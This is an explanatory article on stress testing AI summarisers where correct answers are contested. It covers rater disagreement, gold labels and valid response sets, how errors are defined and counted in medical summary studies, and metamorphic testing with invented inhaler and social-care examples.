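# Stress testing AI systems when the correct answer is subjective

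## What a stress test is and why some tasks have no single right answer

A stress test of an AI system uses inputs chosen to be harder, rarer or more hostile than those in ordinary use, to find where the system fails. Failures are easy to recognise on some tasks, such as adding up an invoice, where the total is either right or wrong. They are harder to recognise when the task is summarising a document, because many summaries of the same text are acceptable, no answer key lists them, and careful readers can disagree about whether a particular one is good enough. Anyone stress testing a summariser, or judging a vendor's claim about its error rate, has to deal with that disagreement before counting errors.

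Take an invented example. A language model, meaning a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, receives the instruction "summarise the main points briefly" and this report:

> A clinic tried a new inhaler on 40 adults with asthma. After eight weeks, 31 reported fewer attacks. Two left the study after developing a rapid heartbeat. The manufacturer paid for the study. A larger trial begins in May.

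Here are two summaries it might produce.

> **Summary A.** In an eight-week study of 40 adults with asthma, 31 reported fewer attacks with a new inhaler. A larger trial begins in May.

> **Summary B.** In a small study funded by the manufacturer, most asthma patients reported fewer attacks with a new inhaler, but two dropped out with heart problems.

Two readers can understand A and B correctly and still prefer different ones. A health planner who tracks trials would probably pick A because it has the exact figures and the date of the next trial. A patient wondering whether to ask for the inhaler would probably pick B because A doesn't mention side effects.

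### Ambiguity, vagueness and rater error

Raters (the people who grade outputs) disagree for several reasons, and the remedies differ. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) calls a task ambiguous when its instructions give too little information to pick out one interpretation. "Main points" is ambiguous because the planner and the patient have different main points. The paper calls a task vague when its instructions do not show where to draw the line. Raters can agree that a summary should be true to its source but disagree about whether "heart problems" is a fair paraphrase of "a rapid heartbeat" or an exaggeration, because the instruction sets no limit on how loose a paraphrase may be.

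Rater error is a plain mistake, such as skimming past the figure of 31 out of 40 and marking "most" as false. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, count an answer as an error if it is not among those the same person would consistently endorse when doing the task carefully. A rater who looks again with full attention and still thinks "heart problems" goes too far is expressing a real disagreement.

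Naming the intended reader removes the ambiguity in "main points", and a written rule about paraphrase can reduce the vagueness, but neither prevents mistakes by tired raters. Testers often combine several ratings into one by majority vote. This works fairly well for careless mistakes, because raters mostly make them on different items. But when raters disagree because some read as the planner and others as the patient, the vote only shows which kind of reader the panel happened to have more of.

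All of this occurs in real summaries. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) had two graduate students label 2,044 sentences from 412 machine-written summaries. One source text said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had worn a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986, and the summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would read this as a paraphrase, because the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket, but someone who knows nothing about golf would find no basis for it in the text. The prompt had told the models to rely solely on the passage, but that instruction did not settle how much background knowledge a reader may bring to it.

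Another summary described a chemical plant that "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this sentence if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move. Here the ambiguity is in the output, and the rater who must label the sentence cannot tell which reading to grade.

Ding and colleagues also found what they regard as mistakes in an earlier dataset. For example, a news story had reported that five holes-in-one in a day equalled a record, but a summary credited the record to one player for making two. One of the four original annotators had marked the summary's sentence as a harmless addition. New labelling does not eliminate such mistakes, and Ding and colleagues thank a colleague for correcting dozens of errors in their own data.

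How graders treat disputed sentences can substantially change a model's measured error rate. Across all the models, about 74% of sentences were faithful to the source and 15% were not. Another 9% depended on outside knowledge, and under 1% were ambiguous in the way the Xiamen sentence is. For GPT-5, then a leading model, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and 16% fell into the two disputed categories. Its error rate was therefore 6% or 22%, depending on whether the grader counted the disputed sentences as errors.

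In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), linguists found more ambiguity than that, in 131 of 770 sentences from meeting summaries, or 17%. Most of the gap probably comes from definitions. Koupaee and colleagues count a sentence as ambiguous when it rests on an inference the reader has to supply, or when it takes a fact out of context. Only 29% of the 131 cases, about 5% of all the sentences, involve multiple meanings. Both teams set out to measure disagreement about summaries but defined ambiguity differently, so a reader who sees "ambiguous" in a test report should check what it covers.

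*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human judgements on AI responses, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of items and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. The proportion may differ for tasks that leave less room for taste, such as checking a summary against its source. Testers can try to separate error from genuine disagreement in their own data, for example with the procedure in *VariErr NLI* (2024). Annotators explain their labels and later check the explanations, and a label counts as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepts it.

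### Ground truth and its limits

Ground truth, also called the gold label, is the answer a tester treats as correct when scoring outputs. The usual score is the share of items on which the system's answer matches the gold label, which presupposes that each item has exactly one correct answer.

Guerdan and colleagues use a question about insults to show that a task can have more than one correct answer. Raters must answer yes or no to whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" insults somebody. An American rater may read "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, and answer no. A Dutch rater may read it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. The valid response set is the set of all answers that are correct under at least one reasonable reading of the task, and here it contains both yes and no. An item is contested if reasonable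 readings of it lead to different answers.

Guerdan and colleagues therefore define true performance as the probability that the system's answer falls anywhere inside the valid response set:

- gold-label score = P(answer = gold label)
- true performance = P(answer ∈ valid response set)

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no items, 20 of them contested, and the system gives a valid answer every time. If its answers match the gold label on only half of the contested items, it scores 90%, although its true performance is 100%. In a simulation with artificial data, Guerdan and colleagues also found that gold-label scoring understated performance, and that the gap grew as the proportion of contested items rose. They also derive bounds on the true score for a tester who knows only roughly how many items are contested.

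Their framework covers forced-choice tasks, in which the rater picks from a fixed list, and they name summarisation among the tasks it leaves out. Nobody can write down every good summary of the inhaler report, but a tester can ask a forced-choice question about a given summary, such as whether the source supports the statement that two patients dropped out with heart problems. The valid response set is then short enough to list. For this question it contains both yes and no, so the item is contested. For the statement that 31 patients reported fewer attacks, it contains only yes.

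The weak point in the definition is the word "reasonable". A developer can make a poor system look good by calling every awkward item contested, so whoever decides which items are contested must not gain from the decision. Koupaee and colleagues recommend filtering out contested items before grading, and in their data automatic graders agreed better with people once the ambiguous sentences were gone. Filtering is sensible for comparing graders but much less sensible for judging a summariser, whose users will still receive the ambiguous sentences. Guerdan and colleagues add that some tasks, such as labelling harmful speech, are entirely subjective, so removing the ambiguous items would defeat the purpose of the test.

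Contested items are easy to confuse with the oracle problem, which software testers have known about for decades. The oracle problem is the lack of a practical way to tell whether a given output is correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, define a test oracle as the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct. An oracle is easy to build for a function that identifies leap years. For example, 1900 is divisible by 100 but not by 400, so "leap year" is the wrong answer. For most real programs, nobody knows the right output in advance, and according to *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), the only way to check is often to redo the system's work.

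Summarisation is hard to test because checking a summary can take a lot of work and because people can disagree about what is correct. Whether a summary of a 200-page inspection report has missed a serious defect has a definite answer, but somebody has to read 200 pages to find it. Whether "heart problems" is a fair paraphrase takes seconds to consider, but people still disagree. Paying people to read the report would settle the first question but not the second. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, notes that language models make both problems worse. Their failures can be so rare that testers may need millions of inputs to be confident in a model, far too many to label by hand, and when one input has several valid responses, the labellers may not agree on what counts as correct.

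When people disagree about the right answer, one option is to appoint someone to decide. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls the assumption of a single ground-truth oracle unreasonable, since one engineer's oracle may differ from another's, and then for practical purposes leaves the verdict to the author of the code change under test. The item remains contested, but Mughal and Bilal would ask what one could point to in defending any verdict, and here one could point to the appointment.

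### Where stress tests come from

Most people know the term "stress test" from banking. According to Burr & Forman's *Bank Stress Testing Under The Dodd-Frank Act* (2013), financial institutions had used stress tests for many years before US agencies applied one to the country's 19 largest bank holding companies during the crisis of 2009. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* describes how the agencies estimated losses under two scenarios, a baseline that reflected the consensus forecast and a more adverse one. They wanted to know how much capital each bank needed to survive a downturn worse than the forecast. Congress later required such tests every year. Because a bank's shortfall is measured in dollars, supervisors avoid most of the arguments described above.

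In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) took the term "stress test" from engineering and software testing, where it means pushing a system beyond its normal operating capacity to expose weaknesses. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They sorted a leading model's errors into types, then generated thousands of new items that targeted those types. Adding "and true is true" to the second sentence of each pair cut the model's accuracy from 74% to 47%, although the phrase doesn't change the right answer. Ambiguous items made up 6% of the errors they had examined. Naik and colleagues left these out of the stress tests because they thought a model couldn't reasonably be expected to handle them, so the tests omit what is the hard part of testing a summariser.

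*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that includes tests that need no labels. These tests use what software engineers call a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, replacing one place name with another in a customer's complaint should not change whether a program classifies the customer as angry, but in one commercial product it did in about 21% of cases.

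*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines stress tests as evaluations that probe a model by observing its outputs on specifically designed inputs. It also gives a reason to run them even when a model scores well on ordinary test data. A training process can be underspecified, meaning that it can produce many models that score equally well on that data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from genetic data. All did about equally well on British patients, who resembled the training data. Their accuracy varied far more widely on other patients, and the British scores were almost useless for predicting which models would do well on them (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 is perfect).

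The meaning of "stress testing" still varies. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a report on a pilot organised from Singapore, uses it as another name for non-adversarial simulation of rare and edge cases, and classes attacks on the system separately as red-teaming. Naik and colleagues, by contrast, included adversarial examples in their stress tests from the start. Here the term covers both, because a summariser that loses the side effects fails its reader whether the source was badly scanned or somebody planted an instruction in it.

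A few more terms recur in tests of summarisers. An unsupported claim, often called a hallucination, is a statement in a summary that its source does not back. An omission is important source content missing from the summary, such as the two patients with a rapid heartbeat whom Summary A leaves out. An adversarial input is one that somebody built or searched for to make the system fail. A model judge is a language model that grades the outputs of an AI system. Testers used model judges in 14 of the use cases in the AI Verify Foundation's pilot.

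The tester first defines what counts as an error, then tests the system on altered, rare and hostile inputs, repeating the runs because the same input can produce a different summary each time. People and model judges then grade the outputs, and the tester uses the grades to compute a limit on the error rate. Finally, whoever is responsible for the system decides whether to release it and which outputs a person must check.

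## Deciding what will count as a wrong output

Testers have to define an error before they can count errors in summaries, and this can take longer than the testing. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired the organisations behind 17 applications built on language models with 16 specialist testing firms. Fifteen of the applications did at least some summarisation. Testers examined the risk of inaccuracy, including problems with completeness and robustness, most often, in 15 applications. They examined compliance with application-specific rules in nine, and harmful content also in nine. The teams spent so long deciding what to test and how that they had little time left to run the tests, and most used only a few hundred test cases. Thirteen of the 17 reported difficulty finding or generating suitable test data.

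The organisers did not request or see the test results. The pilot is therefore good evidence of what practitioners choose to test and where they get stuck, but not of how accurate the 17 applications were or whether the tests caught the errors that mattered.

### Dividing the task into parts

A tester can break the question "is this a good summary?" into smaller ones. Some of these have answers that anyone can check against the source, such as whether a number is right. Others need an expert to write a rule. A few stay contested whatever anyone writes. For the inhaler report, the division might look like this:

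| Question about a summary | Kind of question | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it give the right number of patients who improved? | Checkable | Compare with the source |
| Does it mention the two patients who left the study? | Checkable | Look for them |
| May "most" stand for 31 out of 40? | Needs a rule | An expert decides once, for all summaries |
| May "heart problems" stand for "a rapid heartbeat"? | Needs a rule | A doctor decides how loose a paraphrase may be |
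| Is next May's trial a main point? | Contested | Record the disagreement |

The tester also has to mark the critical facts, which are those whose loss or distortion makes a summary unacceptable whatever its other merits. If the readers are patients, the two withdrawals are probably a critical fact, so Summary A fails even though every statement in it is true, but it may pass if the readers are planners who track trials. Choosing the critical facts means judging what readers will do with the summary, but checking them afterwards is quick. In the pilot, for example, the testers of an assistant for anti-money-laundering staff checked whether its narratives contained the right amounts, dates, names and critical instructions.

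Written rules can remove a lot of disagreement between graders with little effort. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied hotel highlights, short promotional summaries that a language model writes from a hotel's description and reviews. They decided that subjective praise such as "a local gem" is not an error, even if nothing in the source supports it. Without that rule, a strict grader and a lenient one would have reported very different error rates for the same highlights.

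Checking facts one at a time can miss misleading passages, because each fact can match the source while the whole gives the wrong impression. Schmidtová and her co-authors asked crowd workers to mark "misleading" passages, meaning information taken out of context, and the workers marked some in 19% of highlights. A list of names and numbers would miss many of these. However, the 19% is unreliable, because only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. When in-house experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages, they also found no error of any kind in slightly over half.

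Contested questions should stay in the test but be counted separately. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether an error rate includes the disputed sentences, and including them made a large difference to GPT-5's rate.

### The Changi General Hospital test

The most detailed example from the pilot comes from Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore. Its application summarises reports of colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) and laboratory reports on any tissue removed. Each summary ends with a recommendation on follow-up examinations, and this recommendation should agree with a guideline from the US Multi-Society Task Force.

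Before the pilot, the hospital scored its summaries with an off-the-shelf metric and was unsure whether the scores matched expert judgement. The AI Verify Foundation explains that such a metric can mislead by giving equal weight to every key claim in the source. Suppose a report contains ten key claims and the summary gets nine right. The summary scores 90% whether the tenth claim was a minor detail or the number of polyps, the growths that the examination looks for. Getting the number of polyps wrong may be a "deal-breaker" that invalidates the whole score, so a critical fact like this should not be averaged with the other claims.

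AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* describes what the hospital and its testing partner, the consulting firm SoftServe, did about this. The hospital changed its prompt so that the application produced eight key facts in a fixed format, including the number and size of polyps. Hospital staff and medical experts supplied the correct facts and the correct recommendation for about 100 anonymised past reports. SoftServe also turned the guideline into a computer program that works out which recommendation follows from a given set of facts. Scripts then made four comparisons:

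- the application's facts with the experts' facts;
- the application's recommendation with the experts' recommendation;
- the application's facts with each other (if it found no adenomas, a type of polyp, it should not give a size for the largest one);
- the application's recommendation with the one that the coded guideline gives.

The work took around 30 hours. The results are confidential, but the partners published some observations. The most useful is that the application sometimes made the right recommendation even though it had got a fact wrong. This can happen when a recommendation depends on several criteria. For example, a rule might call for an early repeat examination if a patient has many polyps or one large polyp. If the application's summary miscounts the polyps but reports the large one, the recommendation will still be right. A tester who checked only the recommendation would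 miss the error, which could harm a later patient who has many small polyps.

Even the checkable parts depended on human judgement. The coded guideline lacked some edge cases, and it was sometimes unclear how a recommendation followed from the guideline. The partners had planned to check the experts' answers for internal contradictions but did not do so during the pilot, so a mistake in the answer key could have gone unnoticed and made a correct summary look wrong. They also noted that source reports vary more than 100 examples can capture. In addition, a summary could omit a finding outside the eight facts and still pass all four comparisons.

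### Two meanings of "faithful"

Testers often say that a summary should be faithful to its source. The AI Verify Foundation warns that faithfulness metrics may measure whether the source supports the summary or only whether the source doesn't contradict it. Suppose a summary of the inhaler report says that patients used the inhaler twice a day. The report doesn't mention how often they used it, so the statement is faithful only in the second sense. A statement that 20 patients left the study is unfaithful in both senses, because the report says two did.

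The definition of a wrong output can change the measured error rate several times over. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Emergency doctors then checked the summaries for two kinds of false statement. An inaccuracy conflicted with the note, such as calling an examination positive when it was negative. A hallucination stated something the note gave no information about, such as a neurology appointment that nobody had arranged. The doctors found inaccuracies in 10% of summaries and hallucinations in 42%. Counting only contradictions would therefore give an error rate of roughly 10%, while counting every unsupported statement would give at least 42%.

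For a medical record, it is usually safer to require that the source back every statement, since a plausible invention is hard for the next doctor to spot. But this standard also catches additions that do little harm. GPT-4 often added advice on when to return to hospital, and much of it was appropriate for the patient's condition, though no doctor had written it down. Williams and colleagues counted these additions as hallucinations, following a protocol they had written in advance. Other errors arose because software had removed identifying details from the test notes and GPT-4 sometimes filled in the blanks. When Williams and colleagues excluded both groups of errors after the fact, the share of summaries with no errors rose from 33% to 47%. They reported both figures, so readers can decide whether the exclusions are fair. If they had written the definition after seeing the outputs and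 published only the 47%, readers could not have known that anything had been excluded.

### Who decides, and how bad an error is

The people who define errors need to know what readers will do with the summary, and they should not gain from a low error count. People who meet both conditions are hard to find. At Changi, a designated medical practitioner helped define good and bad outcomes. The AI Verify Foundation recommends involving such experts at every stage, from choosing the risks to interpreting the results. It adds that organisations underestimate how much of the experts' time this takes. The pilot required an outside firm to do the testing, but the organisation whose application was being tested still chose which risks mattered.

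*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) met the first condition better than the second. Fifty doctors checked notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of medical consultations. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience settled their disagreements. But all the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose prompts the study was testing, and the senior clinicians belonged to the company's team. The clinicians' verdicts may well be right, but a buyer would want an outsider to settle the close cases.

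Asgari and colleagues graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and as minor otherwise. They graded 44% of hallucinations as major, compared with 17% of omissions. They then rated the risk of major errors by combining how often an error occurred with how much harm it could do, as makers of medical devices do. Outside medicine, Schmidtová and colleagues graded errors in hotel highlights by whether a customer would be unlikely to complain, might complain, or would probably ask for compensation.

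Williams and colleagues had one senior emergency doctor score each error's potential for harm from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The mean was 0.57, which they describe as low. Yet one error scored 6, because GPT-4 had filled a blank in the note with "vertigo, likely due to a stroke" when the patient had a migraine. Two omissions scored 4, the level for potential permanent harm, and one of them left out that staff had raised a stroke alert. A mean over more than 100 mostly trivial errors hides these cases. The number of summaries with a serious error is more useful for a release decision than the average severity of errors.

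The two medical studies also differ on which kind of error is worse. Williams and colleagues scored omissions as more harmful on average than hallucinations (0.67 against 0.42), the reverse of what Asgari and colleagues found. Different definitions probably explain much of this gap. The emergency doctors counted sensible but unrecorded advice as hallucinations, which lowers the average harm score for hallucinations.

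People can also disagree about how severe an error is. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, raters agreed less about whether health advice was safe than about its other qualities. Their agreement on safety was 0.44 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study suggests that clinicians differ in how much risk they tolerate.

Omissions raise a similar problem, because a rater must first decide what was important enough to include. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a tool that points reviewers to source content that a summary has probably left out. On 15 doctor–patient conversations, it missed an average of 6.7% of the omissions one clinician had labelled and 21.0% of those another had labelled. Fifteen conversations are too few to say how typical this result is. Still, a tester would do well to have at least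 two people assign severity independently and to publish how often they differ, because with a single scorer, as in the emergency study, nobody can tell which scores another doctor would dispute.

Many studies never define what counts as a wrong output. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which only one analysed the risk to patients.

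### Errors per sentence and errors per summary

An error rate also depends on what the tester divides by. Suppose that 1.5% of a system's sentences are wrong, that every summary has 30 sentences, and that errors occur independently of each other. The chance that all 30 sentences are right is 0.985 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.64. The share of summaries with at least one error is therefore

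1 − (1 − 0.015)³⁰ ≈ 36%.

If each summary has 30 sentences, a vendor could truthfully advertise the system as 98.5% accurate per sentence even though about one summary in three contains a mistake. If errors cluster, fewer summaries are affected. A thousand summaries would contain 450 wrong sentences, and if every affected summary had three of them, only 150 summaries, or 15%, would have an error.

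Published rates for medical summaries mix the two units. Asgari and colleagues report hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, Williams and colleagues in 42% of summaries. Bedi and colleagues quote both figures together, noting that the 42% refers to whole summaries. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives a single range for reported hallucination rates, from 1.47% to 61.6%, and its lower end matches the per-sentence figure. Somebody who took 1.47% and 42% at face value would think one system almost thirty times worse than the other. Counted in the same way, the two come out close together:

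| | Consultation notes (Asgari) | Emergency summaries (Williams) |
|---|---|---|
| Published hallucination rate | 1.47% of sentences | 42% of summaries |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Summaries with at least one | 36% at most | 42% |
| Published omission rate | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 47% of summaries |
| Omissions per summary | 3.8 | 0.64 |

The figure of 0.42 is 191 flagged sentences divided by 450 notes. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so independent errors would have affected about 35% of them. But the errors clustered, as in one experiment where GPT-4 extracted a list of facts before writing the note and produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes. Even if every other flagged sentence had fallen in a different note, at most 162 of the 450 notes (36%) could have contained one.

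The unit of counting thus explains most of the gap, and the differences in definition largely cancel out. Fifteen of the 48 hallucinations in the emergency summaries were blanks that GPT-4 had filled in, and the consultation transcripts had no such blanks. But Asgari and colleagues counted contradictions as hallucinations, while Williams and colleagues put them in a separate category, with 10 cases. Without the blanks and with the contradictions, the 100 emergency summaries contain 43 errors, or 0.43 per summary, which is almost exactly the rate for the consultation notes.

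The close agreement is partly luck, because the settings differed in several ways and nobody can now separate their effects. The emergency summaries were shorter, with a median of 235 words, so their rate per sentence was probably still higher. They came from real patients' notes and a single prompt. The consultations were mock ones, and the 1.47% pools 18 experiments, most of which tested different prompts. One experiment started from a deliberately bad note, and another used notes written by clinicians. Both studies used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the model explains little of any difference between their rates. Current models may do better or worse, and neither rate should replace a test of the system that somebody plans to use.

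Studies that use the same unit can still get different results. Bedi and colleagues found that 4.4% of sentences were unsupported in summaries of doctor–patient conversations, three times the rate that Asgari and colleagues had reported for much the same task. Bedi's team used a different summariser and had a language model, rather than doctors, label the sentences. Across their five datasets, the rate ranged from 4.4% to 8.5%.

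Counting omissions per summary reverses the order. Asgari and colleagues' doctors marked nearly six times as many per consultation note as the other doctors did per emergency summary, although the reported rates were 3.45% and 47%. Asgari and colleagues divided by all the sentences in the transcript, about 110 per consultation, many of which a good note leaves out anyway. Both groups of doctors counted only missing content they considered relevant, but those checking consultation notes counted it by transcript sentence, so a fact that took several sentences of conversation could count several times. Most of the omissions they marked (83%) were minor. If only major omissions count, the consultation notes have 0.64 each, the same as the emergency summaries.

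The whole summary is usually the better unit for deciding whether to release a system, because people read and act on all of it. Counts per sentence are more useful to developers, who want to see whether a new prompt has removed some of the errors even when most summaries still contain one. Reporting the number of summaries, their average length and both error rates lets readers compare the result with other studies.

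## Testing without an answer key by changing the input

Answer keys for summaries are expensive because experts have to write them, as they did at Changi General Hospital. Metamorphic testing avoids most of this work, so a tester can use thousands of documents that nobody has labelled. The tester runs the system on a document, changes the document in a known way, runs the system again, and checks whether the output changed as it should. For example, if the tester changes the number of falls in a patient's note from four to nine, a summary of the new note should not give the number as four. The tester can check this without deciding what makes a good summary of either note.

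### How a metamorphic test works

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, divide the method into four steps:

1. Take an ordinary document, called the source input. It needs no label.
2. Make a controlled change to it, which produces the follow-up input.
3. Run the system on both.
4. Check whether the two outputs are related as expected. If they are not, the test reports a violation, which may need a closer look.

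The metamorphic relation is the rule that says what to expect. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the system, x₁ is the source input and x₂ is the follow-up input. R_in describes how the inputs are related, for example "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁". R_out describes how the outputs must then be related, for example "f(x₁) and f(x₂) are the same". A violation occurs when R_in is true and R_out is false. If R_in is false, perhaps because the paraphrase changed the meaning, the rule does not apply, and a difference between the outputs is not evidence of a fault.

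If the relation is sound, violating it shows that the system has a fault, but a system can satisfy the relation and still be wrong.

In *LLMORPH*, a paper describing their testing tool, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) gave GPT-4o the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and asked which geological features glaciers form. The prompt told the model to use only that sentence and to write "unknown" if it could not answer. GPT-4o wrote "unknown". When the tool added stray spaces to the input, which should make no difference, GPT-4o wrote "cirque".

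Cho and colleagues regard "unknown" as the correct answer. A geologist might object that glaciers do carve cirques, and question how strictly to take the instruction to use only the sentence. The test works without settling this. If only one answer is correct, GPT-4o got one version of the question wrong. If both answers belong to the valid response set, GPT-4o made no error, but stray spaces still decided which answer the user got. A violation on a contested item therefore shows that the system is inconsistent, but not necessarily that it is wrong.

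### Four tests on one note

Suppose a summariser condenses social-care notes for a manager who decides how much help each person receives. This is an invented note:

> Mr Hall is 84 and lives alone in a first-floor flat. His daughter visits on Sundays and does his shopping. He has fallen four times since January and can no longer climb the stairs without help.

The critical facts for this reader are the falls and the stairs. A tester could make four changes to the note:

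| Change to the note | What the summary should keep | What should change in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the paragraphs about the daughter and the falls | Both critical facts | Nothing of substance |
| Add "The council repainted the hallway last summer" | Both critical facts | Nothing of substance |
| Change "four times" to "nine times" | The difficulty with stairs | The number of falls |
| Change "Mr" to "Mrs", "he" to "she" and so on | Both critical facts, stated just as plainly | The title and pronouns |

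Reordering the note, adding the sentence and swapping the gender are invariance tests, because the substance of the summary should stay the same. Changing the number is a directional test, because the summary should change in a particular way. If C(s) stands for the set of critical facts that a summary s states, the invariance tests require

C(f(x₁)) = C(f(x₂)),

and the directional test requires that C(f(x₂)) contain "nine falls" and not "four falls".

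Each change needs care. The paragraphs about the daughter and the falls can trade places because neither depends on the other, but moving the opening paragraph to the end would leave it unclear who "his" refers to in "his daughter". An account of an illness, told in the order it happened, may not make sense in any other order. The test is still worth running where the order doesn't affect the meaning, because earlier research has found that the position of information in a document affects language models' summaries.

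An added sentence has to be irrelevant to the reader's decision, and people can disagree about what is irrelevant. "His daughter's car has broken down" sounds trivial, but she does Mr Hall's shopping, so a care manager might want to know. If reasonable readers disagree about whether the summary should mention the car, the test has no agreed expected result, and the tester should pick another sentence.

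The result of the number test can depend on whether the tester has marked the number as critical. "Mr Hall has had several falls" is true of both versions of the note, so if both summaries say this, both fail if the number is critical and both pass if a rough idea is enough. A summary of the changed note that still says "four" is wrong under either rule. The new number should also be plausible, because a summariser might reasonably treat 900 falls as a typing error and leave the figure out.

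### Comparing two acceptable summaries

Checking the expected relation is easy when the output is a label, because two labels are either the same or different. But two summaries of the same note will usually differ in wording and sometimes in content. A tester therefore has to check whether summaries of the original and changed notes differ more from each other than two summaries of the original do.

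A model's output can vary a lot even when the input stays the same. In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model summarise one news article 100 times with the same prompt and settings. The summaries' BERTScores, which estimate how close a text is in meaning to a reference summary, ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. A tester who swapped two paragraphs of the article and saw the score drop from 0.71 to 0.41 could easily mistake chance for an effect of the swap. The study tested only models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may vary less.

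The tester can find out how much difference to tolerate by rerunning the system on the unchanged note. Suppose the system summarises Mr Hall's original note 20 times and the tester measures the similarity of all 190 pairs of summaries. If 95% of the pairs have a similarity above 0.6, the tester can use 0.6 as the limit and flag a summary of the changed note only if its similarity to a summary of the original is below 0.6. Some flags will still be due to chance, since 5% of the pairs from the unchanged note would have failed too.

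Cho and colleagues instead used fixed limits, treating two answers as equivalent if their similarity score exceeded 0.8 and as different if it was below 0.4. They chose these values from preliminary results to keep 75% of the real faults, so some would be missed. The same limits may not suit another task, or a summariser whose outputs vary more.

Overall similarity is also a poor guide to whether a critical fact has changed. Two summaries that differ only in that one says "four falls" and the other "nine falls" are very similar as texts. Summaries A and B of the inhaler report are much less similar, yet each is acceptable to some readers. It is better to compare how often each critical fact appears. If 19 of 20 summaries of the original note mention the stairs, but only 8 of 20 do after the paragraphs are swapped, paragraph order almost certainly affects whether the summaries mention them.

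Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MTAS*, designed a comparison for summaries. They used five relations, based on changes that preserve a document's meaning or its focus, and scored each pair of summaries on similarity of meaning and agreement about facts. This combined score matched human judgement significantly better than a set of existing metrics. They also reported many inconsistencies in the leading summarisers of the time, without needing reference summaries. Newer systems have since overtaken those summarisers, so the relations and the scoring are now more useful than the results.

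The choice of measure can decide whether a summariser appears robust. In *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024) started with articles that had human-written summaries. For each sentence of the human summary, they found the most similar sentence in the article and had a language model paraphrase it. Then they compared the summaries that four models, including GPT-3.5, produced from the original and paraphrased articles. The paraphrasing was supposed to preserve the articles' meaning, so the quality of the summaries should have stayed the same.

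Paraphrasing the input lowered ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with the human one, by 21% to 32% on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and by up to 50% on another dataset. But BERTScore, another measure, fell by less than 1% on the CNN and Daily Mail articles for three of the four models. On one dataset, GPT-3.5's ROUGE scores rose by 11% to 16%.

Askari and colleagues conclude that language models are not consistent summarisers, but much of the drop in ROUGE-2 may instead come from their choice of which sentences to paraphrase. They paraphrased the sentences closest in wording to the human summaries, so even a good summary of the changed article would probably share fewer word pairs with the human one. Their human ratings give some independent support for their conclusion, though the evidence is weak, with only three student raters for each combination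 of model and dataset. Across eight combinations, raters ranked summaries of the original articles best in three, summaries of the paraphrased articles best in one, and the human-written summaries best in the other four. All four models are also several generations old, so a tester should repeat the experiment on the system being tested and compare facts instead of word pairs.

### How many violations are real faults

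Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers for metamorphic relations, found 44 that defined usable ones, and compiled a catalogue of 191 relations for 24 language tasks. They implemented 36 of the relations and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, none of which is a leading model today. Each test compared the output for an original input with the output for an altered one. On average, 18% of the tests violated the relation being tested, but the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. GPT-4 had the lowest violation rate, at 14%.

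These figures come from four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two people or things. The catalogue also includes 17 relations for summarisation, but the experiment did not cover that task, so the figures are not estimates for summarisers.

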